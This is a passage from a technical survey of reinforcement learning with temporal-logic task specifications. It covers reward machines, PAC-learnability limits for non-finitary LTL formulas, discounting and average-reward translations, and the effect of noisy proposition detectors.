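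Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, replace true and false with numbers from 0 to 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" the highest. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, they define

$$\text{balanced} = \frac{0.209 - |\text{angle}|}{0.209}$$

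with a value of 0 for any angle above 0.209 radians. If the largest tilts under three policies are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2, then G balanced has values of 0.90, 0.52 and 0.04. One formula can therefore rank three deterministic policies, which ordinary LTL can't do. It still doesn't add anything up, since one large tilt lowers the value as much as ten equally large ones.

At each training step, the agent receives the formula's current numerical value, multiplied by a weight, as a reward. On Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, average task completion with this method was 94.8%, compared with 4.8% for true-or-false monitors and 99.1% for the environment's hand-written reward. On Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the true-or-false monitor did better, with 62.2% compared with 59.0% for the numerical version. This contradicts Adalat and Belardinelli's summary that the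 numerical version always matches or beats the true-or-false one.

Designers have to invent suitable numbers for each environment, and these can mislead. Straight-line distance to a goal, for instance, ignores obstacles. The comparison may also favour the numerical monitors, because in the pole task "completion" is the average of the same two quantities that they reward. The reward for G balanced depends on the worst tilt so far, but Adalat and Belardinelli's extended state doesn't include that number. So two agents with upright poles can be in the same extended state and earn different rewards because one pole tilted earlier.

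Signal temporal logic combines measurements with time limits, as in "come within 0.5 metres of the charger in the next 5 seconds". It also gives each formula a number, called its robustness, that is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false. If the robot's closest approach in those 5 seconds is 0.2 metres, the robustness is 0.3, and if it is 0.9 metres, the robustness is −0.4. Subramani and colleagues treat this logic as equivalent to LTL when time moves in discrete steps, so its main advantages in that setting are shorter formulas and the robustness values.

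In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use signal temporal logic formulas as the events that move a reward machine from one internal state to another. In one of their tasks, an agent on a grid has to pick up a key and then open a door, although it sees only a 7 by 7 area around itself. A formula can also detect that an agent is stuck, so the machine can end the attempt.

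A formula about the next 5 seconds has no definite robustness until those seconds have passed. If the robot has come no closer than 0.9 metres after 2 seconds, the final robustness could be anything from −0.4 to 0.5. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore recommend triggering events with formulas that have short time limits, and they add the robustness of these formulas over a sliding window to the agent's observations. They use formulas about a whole attempt only to evaluate the agent afterwards, because their running values are poor predictors of the outcome and rewards based on them would be hard to keep Markov.

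## Can an agent learn a temporal-logic task from experience?

Some tasks can be stated exactly in temporal logic but cannot be learned with a guarantee. Agents usually start without knowing their environment's transition probabilities and have to estimate them from experience. A small error in these estimates has only a small effect on a policy's expected discounted return, but it can change the probability that the policy satisfies the formula from 1 to 0.

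### Never slipping and almost never slipping

An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy from a number of samples that the designer can bound in advance. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy that scores within ε of the best possible. The bound may depend on ε, δ, n and m, but not on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable.

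Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it is true. L ∧ X R is finitary because the first two presses settle it. None of the four tasks for the room is finitary. For example, a robot that has looked for the fridge for a million steps without finding it may still find it on the next step.

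Suppose a robot's task is to stay on a ledge forever, written G ledge. It can hold its position with a brake or with its motor. One of them never slips, and the other slips with probability one in a million at each step. As in the pit example, the robot satisfies the task with probability 1 if it always uses the safe device and with probability 0 if it always uses the other.

The robot doesn't know which device is safe, so it tests both for a total of 10,000 steps. Its trainer puts it back on the ledge after any fall. The chance that it never slips during the test is at least 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If it never slips, it has learned nothing about which device is safe and has to guess. No policy is near-optimal in both possible environments, so in at least one of them the guess is wrong at least half the time.

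This gives a lower bound on the number of samples N. If the dangerous device slips with probability p, the robot sees no slip with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in one of the two environments it then fails at least half the time. Keeping the failure rate below δ therefore requires

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For δ = 0.1, N is about 1.6 million if p is one in a million, and about 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. The robot doesn't know p, so no N it picks is large enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues prove that the bound holds even for a learner that can try any action in any state without first traveling there.

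Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each of these has an endless, repeating course of events in which, at every point, later events could still satisfy or violate the formula. A robot that forever moves back and forth between the table and the fridge satisfies the patrol formula, but it would violate the formula if it got stuck for good at any point. A robot that forever wanders over empty squares violates F fridge, but a single visit to the fridge at any time would satisfy it. They turn each such course of events into a pair of environments. In one, the first action occasionally leads to lasting success and the second to lasting failure, and in the other the actions are swapped.

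For finitary formulas, an algorithm can use the product environment and give a reward after the fixed number of steps if the formula is true. Known algorithms for fixed-length tasks then provide the guarantee.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on F h, "eventually reach state h", in one of these pairs of environments. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. A designer who doesn't know p therefore can't tell when the algorithms have learned the task.

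### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved independently, at the same time, that no algorithm is PAC for all "always" tasks. It attributes this to a lack of robustness, since the best policy for a slightly wrong model of the environment can be one of the worst in the real environment. In the ledge example, a model error of one in a million is enough to cause this.

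*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a later tutorial by the same four researchers (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), gives the same assessment. Allowing more than a polynomial number of samples doesn't help, because the impossibility result holds however fast the permitted number grows with n, m, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Guarantees are possible again if the designer knows more about the environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the ledge robot's designer knows that any nonzero chance of slipping is at least one in a million, 4.6 million tests of one device without a slip are enough to be 99% sure that the device is safe. Other algorithms require the designer to know which transitions are possible, or how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour. Yang and colleagues also describe an algorithm that returns the best error bound it can find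 in the time available, although this bound can be 1, which holds for any estimate.

Jothimurugan and colleagues note that tasks with a fixed time limit are often sufficient in practice. But the limit changes what formulas mean. When there is a last step, G F fridge and F G fridge both mean only that the robot is at the fridge on that step, so they no longer distinguish returning to the fridge from staying there. Time limits are also tedious to write in plain LTL, since "stay on the ledge for 100 steps" needs 100 clauses.

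### Turning endless tasks into rewards

Most learning methods for LTL build a product environment, attach rewards to it and run a standard algorithm. Discounting causes problems even for the simple task F charger. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut that works half the time and otherwise traps it for good, or wait for a door that opens with probability 0.01 at each step. Waiting satisfies the task with probability 1, and the shortcut with probability 0.5.

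Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step at the charger, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. By a formula from Jothimurugan and colleagues, the shortcut has an expected return of 4.5 and waiting has 0.74, so the robot learns to take the shortcut. Raising γ to 0.999 makes waiting better, but the shortcut is better again if the door opens only one time in 10,000. Alur and colleagues prove that no combination of discount factor and reward machine works for every set of transition probabilities, even if the rewards can depend on the full history.

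Long-run average rewards solve this particular problem. If the robot earns 1 for every step after it has reached the charger, its average reward equals the probability that it reaches the charger. For "always" tasks, it can earn 1 for every step until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

Patrols are harder because average reward depends on how often something happens, while the formula requires only that it keeps happening. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that always makes progress once every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, makes progress at every step and otherwise never makes any. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. But with a reward of 1 for progress, their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so an agent maximising average reward would choose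 the wrong policy. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only labels can express "infinitely often" through average rewards in every environment.

An automaton for an endless task also needs a different rule for success, because the task has no final state. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets of transitions, and each pair has a "good" set and a "bad" set. The automaton accepts a course of events if, for at least one pair, good transitions happen infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. In 2014, Sadigh and others proposed a separate reward function for each pair, with a positive reward for good transitions and a larger penalty for bad ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, a policy that maximises one of these rewards also does so, given a suitable penalty and discount factor.

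Hahn and colleagues showed that this method can miss the best policy and underestimate the satisfaction probability. For example, suppose a coin toss puts the robot in a room with only a table or in a room with only a fridge, and its task is to settle permanently at either object, F G table ∨ F G fridge. The automaton can have one pair, and so one reward function, for each object. The reward function for the table penalises every step the robot spends away from the table, so in the fridge room the robot loses the same amount whatever it does and has no reason to settle at the fridge. The other reward function has the same problem in the table room. Each reward function therefore has optimal policies that succeed only half the time, although the robot could always succeed.

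### Translations that are correct in the limit

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a Büchi automaton, which marks only good transitions and accepts a run if they occur infinitely often. With this simpler rule, the automaton has to guess for some formulas. For F G fridge, the agent gets an extra action to declare that it will stay at the fridge from then on. After that, every step at the fridge is a good transition, and leaving makes the run fail. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses automata of this kind, and describes turning the Rabin rule into a reward as difficult or even impossible.

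In Hahn and colleagues' method, each good transition ends the run in success with a small probability η, and the agent maximises its chance of success. If good transitions keep occurring forever, success is certain, however rare they are. With this method, the two policies in the earlier comparison correctly score 1 and 0.5.

The score is only approximate, because a run can end in success before it goes wrong. Suppose a robot patrols a route and has a one-in-a-million chance of getting stuck on each circuit. Its satisfaction probability is 0, but with η = 0.001 it scores about 0.999. A safer alternative with a satisfaction probability of 0.9 would score lower. The score ranks the two correctly only if η is below about nine in a million. The right η therefore depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. Alur and colleagues report that, in practice, people choose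 a value close to the limit and hope it is close enough.

A 2020 method by Bozkurt and others uses two discount factors. In accepting states, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and the lower factor, γ₁, applies. In all other states, it receives no reward and γ₂ applies. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.99999, an agent that visits an accepting state every ten steps gets a return of about 0.99, close to its true probability of satisfying the task, which is 1. But how close to 1 the discount factors must be again depends on the environment.

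Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, found a translation into average rewards that needs no such parameter. They first show that Markov rewards are not enough, using a car that can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station and back. Its task is to visit the station exactly once. After the visit it stays put forever, so its average reward is the reward for staying put. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so Markov rewards cannot distinguish success from failure here. A reward machine can, by counting the visits and giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

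For a general formula, Le and colleagues look for regions of the product environment in which the agent can keep satisfying the formula forever. Rewarding every step in such a region would be a mistake, because a robot that can patrol there could also earn the reward by standing still. They therefore choose one action for each state so that an agent that follows these choices keeps satisfying the formula. The machine gives an average reward of 1 only if the agent eventually sticks to these actions. In the first version, the designer must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Le and colleagues then remove this requirement. The machine doesn't contradict the result of Alur and colleagues, because it reads states and actions as well as labels.

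This 2024 result answers a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. It also shows that average rewards from a reward machine can handle specifications that discounted rewards can't when they are chosen without knowing the transition probabilities. Jothimurugan and colleagues don't discuss the result, and their claim that reduction to rewards can't solve some specifications at all is too broad.

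Le and colleagues also prove that an agent can learn the optimal policy in the limit by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. A robot on the ledge that keeps testing both devices and prefers the one that has never slipped will eventually settle on the right one, but it can't tell when it has done so. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) provides the same kind of guarantee with an algorithm that works in stages, each with its own PAC guarantee, and refines its estimates from one stage to the next. The algorithm learns "eventually" tasks, and any algorithm that can do this can also learn LTL tasks by translation.

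### Operators that expire

A designer who wants a guarantee after finitely many samples can weaken the logic instead. Littman and colleagues did this with geometric LTL, which they designed partly so that a task would keep its meaning when the environment changes. Every temporal operator has a fixed chance η of expiring at each step. "Always" succeeds if nothing has gone wrong by the time it expires, and "eventually" fails if its event hasn't happened by then.

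If the robot on the ledge slips with probability p at each step, its chance of satisfying the geometric version of G ledge is

$$\frac{\eta}{\eta + p - \eta p}$$

The table shows how this score depends on the chance of expiry.

| Chance of expiry per step | Average time to expiry | Score if the robot never slips | Score if it slips one time in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.999 |
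| One in a million | 1 million steps | 1 | 0.5 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion steps | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0 (ordinary LTL) | never expires | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, confusing the brake with the motor lowers the score by only 0.001, so a robot with a tolerance of 0.01 doesn't need to tell them apart. The task is learnable because a slip will probably happen long after the operator has expired, and so barely affects the score. Designers who care about what happens over millions of steps need a smaller η, and learning then requires millions of samples again.

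Expiry also favours speed over reliability. With η = 0.001, a route that is certain to reach the charger after 1,000 steps scores 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A route that takes 100 steps but works only half the time scores about 0.45. The second route therefore scores higher under the geometric formula, although it is half as likely to satisfy the task under ordinary LTL.

Nested operators are harder to interpret. In ordinary LTL, G F fridge requires that at every step, a visit to the fridge still lies ahead. The construction by Littman and colleagues instead checks one "eventually" at a time, starting the next only after the previous one has succeeded. The formula's meaning then depends on how these attempts and the two expiry times interact.

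### Discounting the truth of a formula

Alur, Bastani and colleagues criticise geometric LTL for this unclear treatment of nesting in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. They study a logic that instead gives each course of events a value between 0 and 1. "Eventually p" has value λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, where λ is a discount factor below 1. "Always p" has value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. "And", "or" and "not" work as in Adalat and Belardinelli's logic, so "and" takes the smaller of two values. With λ = 0.999, the two policies on the ledge have expected values of 1 and 0.999, the same as in geometric LTL.

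Discounted LTL is PAC-learnable because late events have little effect on a formula's value. With λ = 0.999, events after about 4,600 steps can change the value by at most 0.01. The algorithm in the proof therefore plans for only that many steps and adds the full history of labels to the state. This shows that learning is possible in principle, but the algorithm is impractical for such a long horizon because there are too many possible histories.

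The optimal policy may also need infinite memory if operators have different discount factors. Suppose the robot waits for a door to open at a random time, and then has to stay at the table for a while before going to the fridge. The formula is

$$F_{0.9}\,G_{0.99}\,\text{table} \;\land\; F_{0.99}\,\text{fridge}$$

where each subscript is the operator's discount factor. A longer stay at the table raises the value of the left half but delays the fridge, which lowers the value of the right half. The best compromise depends on how long the robot has already waited. After one step of waiting, it should stay for about 74 steps, and after 50 steps of waiting, for about 475. Since there is no limit on how long the door may stay closed, no finite memory is enough for every case.

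If all the operators share one discount factor, a finite reward machine can reproduce the formula's value exactly, so standard algorithms apply, but the designer can't make one part of the task more urgent than another. Discounting can also give a positive value to a formula that is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, such as "always stay on the ledge, and eventually leave it". With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, a robot that leaves after 69 steps scores about 0.5.

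Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a condition that covers many such objectives. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For discounted rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.9, for example, H = 44 is enough for a tolerance of 0.1. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable in terms of samples.

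If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, an agent can learn the objective with a bounded amount of computation. The paper proves this for geometric LTL, for a simple kind of reward machine, and for the method of Bozkurt and others with its parameters fixed. The bounds need not be polynomial, so a learnable objective may still take too long to learn in practice.

Among ordinary formulas, only finitary ones meet this condition. An ordinary formula scores either 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal. Under uniform continuity, the first H steps therefore determine whether the formula is true, which is the definition of finitary. Any continuous replacement for a non-finitary formula must use scores between 0 and 1 that depend only slightly on the distant future.

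### Rare rewards and partial credit

Even a finitary formula can be hard to learn in practice, because the agent may get no reward until it has completed the whole task. Suppose the task in the button world is to press R for the first time at step 19. An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and every failed attempt gets the same zero reward.

The automaton can help by giving partial credit, since it records how much of the task the agent has completed. *Do It for HER* lists automated reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide the agent, among the remedies for rare rewards. But a poorly chosen bonus can keep the agent from finishing the task. If the robot in the three-cell corridor earns 0.5 for every step it spends at the table, staying there forever gives a return of 5 for γ = 0.9, which is more than it would get by going on to the fridge.

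A standard form of shaping avoids this by giving each internal state q a value Φ(q) and adding

$$\gamma\,\Phi(q') - \Phi(q)$$

to the reward whenever the automaton moves from q to q′ or stays where it is. For "table, then fridge", let Φ be 0.5 for q₁, when the robot has been to the table, and 0 for q₀ and q₂.

| Step | Move | Internal state | Original reward | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
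| 0 | middle to table | q₀ to q₁ | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | table to middle | stays in q₁ | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | middle to fridge | q₁ to q₂ | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot now earns partial credit as soon as it reaches the table, but its total discounted return is still 0.81. If it stays at the table instead, it loses 0.05 at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses exactly cancels the initial 0.45. The extra terms always cancel, so partial credit changes how quickly the agent finds a good policy without changing which policy is best.

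However, an automaton does not represent the layout of the environment, so it provides no reward for approaching the table. For a task such as F charger, it has no intermediate stage to reward. Designers can reward progress in these cases by using a measure of distance to the target.

Partial credit can also lead an agent to a dead end. In a warehouse example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, a robot has to visit either of two corners and then a target, but only the first corner has a direct path to the target. The automaton gives equal credit for reaching either corner. Their method, DiRL, therefore breaks the formula into a graph of subtasks, learns a policy for each and searches for the route with the highest estimated chance of success. DiRL doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, but it learned pick-and-place tasks with a robot arm from fewer than 400,000 samples and outperformed earlier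 methods.

Agents may also be able to learn their own measure of progress. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) trains an agent to predict its progress without seeing the automaton. On LTL tasks, this agent outperformed methods that use the automaton. It also learned to match a number of a's with the same number of b's, which no finite automaton can check for unlimited counts.

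## Does a task description keep its meaning in a new environment?

A designer may train a robot in one room and then want to set the same task in another. The formula (¬table) U charger can stay the same, but rewards that worked in the first room may produce the wrong behaviour in the second, even if only the transition probabilities differ. Littman and colleagues base their case for temporal logic on this difference. They accept that rewards are excellent for controlling an agent, but argue that rewards are a poor way to describe a task. They compare a reward function to a computer program that takes an environment and produces a policy. A good program should work for every input, whereas designers often have to adjust the rewards and retrain the agent when the environment changes.

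In their view, rewards work best when every outcome can be measured in one unit, such as time, money or energy. Rewards are much harder to set when outcomes don't share a unit, for example when a designer must decide how many seconds of delay would be as bad as scuffing a wall.

### A penalty that stops working

Their main example is easy to adapt to the room. A robot should reach the charger without touching the table, and it has two routes. On the narrow route, it always brushes against the table for one step and then reaches the charger. On the wide route, it normally reaches the charger in the same time without touching anything, but with probability p it slips and gets stuck against the table permanently. The narrow route never satisfies (¬table) U charger, and the wide route satisfies it with probability 1 − p, so the wide route is better for every p below 1.

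Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and −r for every step at the table, with γ = 0.8. The expected returns are

$$J_{\text{narrow}} = 0.8 - r \qquad\qquad J_{\text{wide}} = 0.8(1-p) - 5pr$$

The 5 is the discounted number of steps a stuck robot spends at the table (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …). The wide route has the higher return only if r(1 − 5p) is greater than 0.8p.

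| Chance of getting stuck (p) | Satisfaction probability of the wide route | Penalties r that make the wide route better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | above 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | above 0.16 |
| 0.19 | 0.81 | above 3.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | none |

The designer wants to maximise the chance of never touching the table, but the penalty multiplies the expected discounted number of steps at the table. That number is 1 for the narrow route and 5p for the wide one. Once p is above 0.2, the wide route involves more expected contact, so a larger penalty makes the narrow route more attractive. For p = 0.3, the designer would have to give the robot a reward of more than 0.48 for each step at the table, which Littman and colleagues dismiss because it rewards bumping into things. The penalty stops working when p reaches 1 − γ, so a higher discount factor lowers the threshold. With γ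 = 0.99, a 1% chance of getting stuck is enough to make the penalty fail.

Littman and colleagues' conclusion that no reward function works for p = 0.3 holds only if every step at the table carries the same penalty. The designer can give −1 for the square where the narrow route brushes the table and 0 for the square where the robot gets stuck. The narrow route then has a return of −0.2 and the wide route 0.8(1 − p), so the wide route is better for every p. But the designer has to know in advance which square the robot gets stuck in. In a room where the two squares swap roles, the same rewards make the narrow route better again.

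A more general solution is to add one bit of memory, which Littman and colleagues suggest using to record whether the robot has touched the table, so that only the first contact is penalised. Penalising only the first contact isn't enough, because r would still have to exceed 0.8p/(1 − p), which depends on p. The reward function also has to use the bit to cancel the reward for reaching the charger after a contact, as the formula does. The narrow route then earns nothing for reaching the charger, and the wide route is better for every p below 1, even without a penalty.

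Adding memory to discounted rewards doesn't, in general, make them independent of the environment. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine captures even "eventually" for all transition probabilities. Geometric LTL has a milder form of this problem, because the probability that an operator expires must be set to suit how long the task takes.

### One reward function for several environments

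Abel and colleagues studied the same problem for a designer, Alice, who wants one reward function to work in several environments with the same states and actions. Their linear-programming algorithm can handle her requirements for all the environments together, so it finds a common reward function whenever one exists.

They also prove that there may be no single reward function that expresses a task in every environment, even if the task is expressible in each one separately. In a version of their example with the two lever stations, the agent starts at A or B with equal probability, and Alice wants it to pull red at A and blue at B. In the first environment, red keeps the agent where it is and blue takes it to the other station. The right policy ends up at A and stays there, so Alice can reward being at A. In the second environment, the levers have the opposite effects and the right policy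 ends up at B, so she has to reward being at B, and no reward for being at a station works in both environments.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If Alice can reward actions, she can give 1 for red at A and for blue at B, which works in both environments. Abel and colleagues only suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards.

A small example confirms their suspicion for orderings of policies. Suppose the agent starts at A or B at random, pulls a red or blue lever, and the task ends. Alice ranks "red at both" first and "blue at both" last, with the two mixed policies tied in between. Let x be how much more red earns than blue at A, and y the same difference at B. If both starts are equally likely, the tie requires x = y. If the agent starts at A three times out of four, the tie requires 3x = y. Only x = y = 0 meets both conditions, but it makes all four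 policies tie. The example depends on Alice wanting an exact tie. If she didn't mind how the mixed policies compare, x = y = 1 would work in both environments.

Alice doesn't always need to know exactly which environment the agent will inhabit, although Abel and colleagues infer that she does. If she can list the possible environments, she can run the algorithm on all of them. If she knows the right action in every state, she can reward that action, whatever the transition probabilities are. And if she wants an outcome that a single state captures, such as being at station A, she can reward that state and let the agent find out which lever keeps it there. Not knowing the environment is a problem when the right action depends on probabilities she doesn't know and the goal concerns the whole course of events, as with the two routes past the table.

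A new room may also have different squares, and then rewards attached to the old squares don't apply. Alur and colleagues call a specification "abstract" if it refers only to labels, not to particular states and actions. LTL formulas are abstract, and designers can also write rewards in terms of labels, like the penalty for every step at the table. The machine for long-run average rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* is not abstract, but software can build it from the formula without knowing the transition probabilities.

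| Task description | If only the transition probabilities change | If the states change too |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted rewards for particular states and actions | may need new numbers | needs rewriting |
| Discounted rewards for labels | may need new numbers | needs a new labelling function, and may need new numbers |
| Average-reward machine built from a formula | stays the same | software has to rebuild it, using a new labelling function |
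| LTL formula | stays the same | needs a new labelling function |

### The labelling function has to move too

The last row contains the main objection to Littman and colleagues' argument. A formula keeps its meaning in a new room only if "table" and "charger" keep theirs. In a grid, the designer has to list their squares again. For a robot with a camera, someone has to supply a detector that recognises tables it has never seen, in different light and from different angles. *Do It for HER* points out that most work treats the labelling function as a black box, which makes errors more likely and generalising between tasks harder. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) likewise observes that most of the literature assumes the propositions are observable, either perfectly or with some noise.

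Rewards need a detector too, since a designer who wants to penalise contact with the table has to detect it. A formula still spares the designer the search for the right penalty, but it usually depends more on the detector. An agent that follows a formula with an automaton needs the detector for as long as it operates, whereas an agent trained with Markov rewards needs it only during training, because its finished policy depends only on the state. Detection errors also do more damage to an automaton than to a sum of rewards.

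Suppose the detector misses the table in a fraction m of the steps spent there and gives a false alarm in a fraction f of all other steps, independently each time. If every detection costs 1, the expected discounted penalty is

$$\frac{f}{1-\gamma} + (1-f-m) \times (\text{discounted number of steps at the table})$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the errors don't change the ranking of policies as long as f + m is below 1. If there are other rewards, the errors reduce the penalty's weight relative to them, but a designer who knows f and m can correct for that.

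A single detector error can have a lasting effect on an automaton's state. If the task is F(table ∧ F fridge) and the table detector gives a false alarm in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 steps away from the table is 63%. One false alarm moves the automaton from q₀ to q₁, after which the robot goes to the fridge and stops without having been to the table. For (¬table) U charger, a false alarm before the robot reaches the charger records a permanent failure.

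Detector errors are an even bigger problem for endless tasks. A robot that parks at the fridge forever violates the patrol formula G F(table ∧ F fridge), but the automaton accepts the run with probability 1 because false alarms for the table keep occurring. Conversely, if the fridge detector occasionally misses, an automaton for F G fridge rejects a robot that never leaves the fridge.

### How much to trust a detection

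A detector's accuracy doesn't determine how often its alarms are right. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. When it fires, the probability that the robot is really at a coffee machine is

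$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 0.65$$

because there are so many other squares where it can fire by mistake. This figure depends on the environment. In an office a hundred times larger, with the same two machines, the same calculation gives less than 2%. So even a detector that keeps its accuracy in a new building can become almost useless there, unless the agent takes into account how rare the thing is.

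*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using an unreliable detector with a reward machine. In its running example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, or fool's gold. It has only an estimate of the probability that each square contains gold.

- The naive method treats the likeliest label as certain. One square of pyrite has an estimate of 0.6, so the robot digs there, assumes it has gold and heads for the depot.
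- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each internal state of the machine and treats every detection as fresh evidence. If the robot digs on a square with an estimate of 0.3, the probability that it has gold rises to 0.3. A second dig on the same square raises it to 0.51, and a tenth to 0.97. In reality the square either contains gold or doesn't, so repeated digging should change nothing. The robot learned to dig in the same place again and again.
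- Temporal dependency modelling estimates the machine's internal state from the whole history at once, so it can allow for linked errors. In this example it updates the probability only the first time the robot digs on a square. The robot learned to try several squares before going to the depot.

Which shortcut failed depended on the environment. In a driving task, the agent's camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the traffic light when it reversed through the junction. The light was red less than half the time, so under the naive method the agent assumed it had committed no violation and learned to reverse through red lights. With either of the other methods, it waited for green.

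In a cleaning task, each of three chores had a one-in-three chance of being done already. Independent updating counted this chance again at every step until the agent was almost sure that the kitchen was clean, and the agent often never went in. The naive method worked here because it assumed that nothing was done, so the agent went to look. In the fourth task, agents had to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. They learned to succeed with all three methods, probably because they could move closer to a pillar when unsure.

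Over eight runs per task, temporal dependency modelling came close to an agent with perfect labels in all four environments. Agents with a general-purpose memory but no reward machine made little progress. However, while a detector for "table" can serve any formula about tables, temporal dependency modelling, the best method, needs a model trained to predict the internal states of one particular reward machine, so a designer with a new formula would have to train a new model. For the three larger tasks, Li and colleagues trained such models on 2,000 episodes with correct labels, and the agents also received correct rewards throughout training.

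The other two methods can use ready-made detectors. In the driving task, Li and colleagues asked the vision-language model GPT-4o for the colour of the square the agent was on. It was nearly as effective as a detector trained for the purpose, which suggests that general-purpose models could detect the same propositions in different environments. But the test was a single simple question about a drawn grid, and a more accurate detector doesn't remove the problem of linked errors.

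### Learning the task itself through noisy labels

Li and colleagues supply the reward machine, whereas in the October 2026 version of Parac and colleagues' work, the agent learns one from its own noisy experience. Their method, Prob-IRM, samples several plausible versions of each recorded episode according to how likely the detections were to be right. A logic-based learning program then searches for a simple machine that explains most of these versions, without having to account for every sensor error. The agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person is supervising it.

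The experiments used detectors that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, usually with noise only on the first thing the task required. An earlier method that doesn't account for noise did well on the office tasks with perfect detectors but much worse with noisy ones. Prob-IRM took longer to train than an agent given a correct, handwritten reward machine, but performed about as well. The exception was the task of visiting four places in order with 80% accurate detectors, where one difficult set of maps lowered the results.

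With detectors that were right 80% of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and did far worse at five. At that accuracy, all five detections are right only about a third of the time, so the learner sees few clean examples of success. Detection errors therefore affect long tasks most, and temporal logic makes long tasks easy to write.

When all the detectors for the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the handwritten machine. False detections of the coffee machine and the office gradually raised the estimated probability that the task was complete, which could end the episode too soon. The machine that Prob-IRM learned accumulated this error more slowly. So a specification that is correct for perfect labels is not always the best one to use with imperfect labels.

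Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated noise with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. These recognised mail and coffee well but were poor at recognising decorations, which the robot must not step on. Both Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine then fell short of the best possible performance. Part of the reason may be that the errors are linked, since a trained classifier tends to repeat its mistake on the same square, while Prob-IRM updates its beliefs step by step, much as independent belief updating does.

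## Do agents trained on some formulas carry out new combinations?

Most of the methods described so far train an agent for a single task. A robot that has learned to visit the table and then the fridge has to train again before it can patrol between them. A designer can combine old formulas into a new one in seconds, so it would help if a trained agent could carry out the new formula straight away. But even a clear formula only defines success, and the agent still needs to know how to achieve it.

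### Meanings combine, but best policies may not

The meaning of an LTL formula depends only on the meanings of its parts. For example, the sequences that satisfy φ ∧ ψ are exactly those that satisfy both φ and ψ. No such rule turns a policy for φ and a policy for ψ into a policy for φ ∧ ψ. In the button world, "always L" satisfies the formula L with certainty and "always R" satisfies R with certainty, but no policy satisfies L ∧ R, because the agent can press only one button at a time.

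The best policies for compatible tasks may still fail to combine. Suppose the 5 by 5 room, with its centre square at (0, 0), has tables at (−2, 0) and (2, 1) and fridges at (0, −2) and (2, 2). The robot starts in the centre, its moves never fail, and it earns 1 on the step that completes F table ∧ F fridge.

| Route | Steps to the first object | Steps to the second | Total | Return (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
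| Nearest table, then nearest fridge | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.59 |
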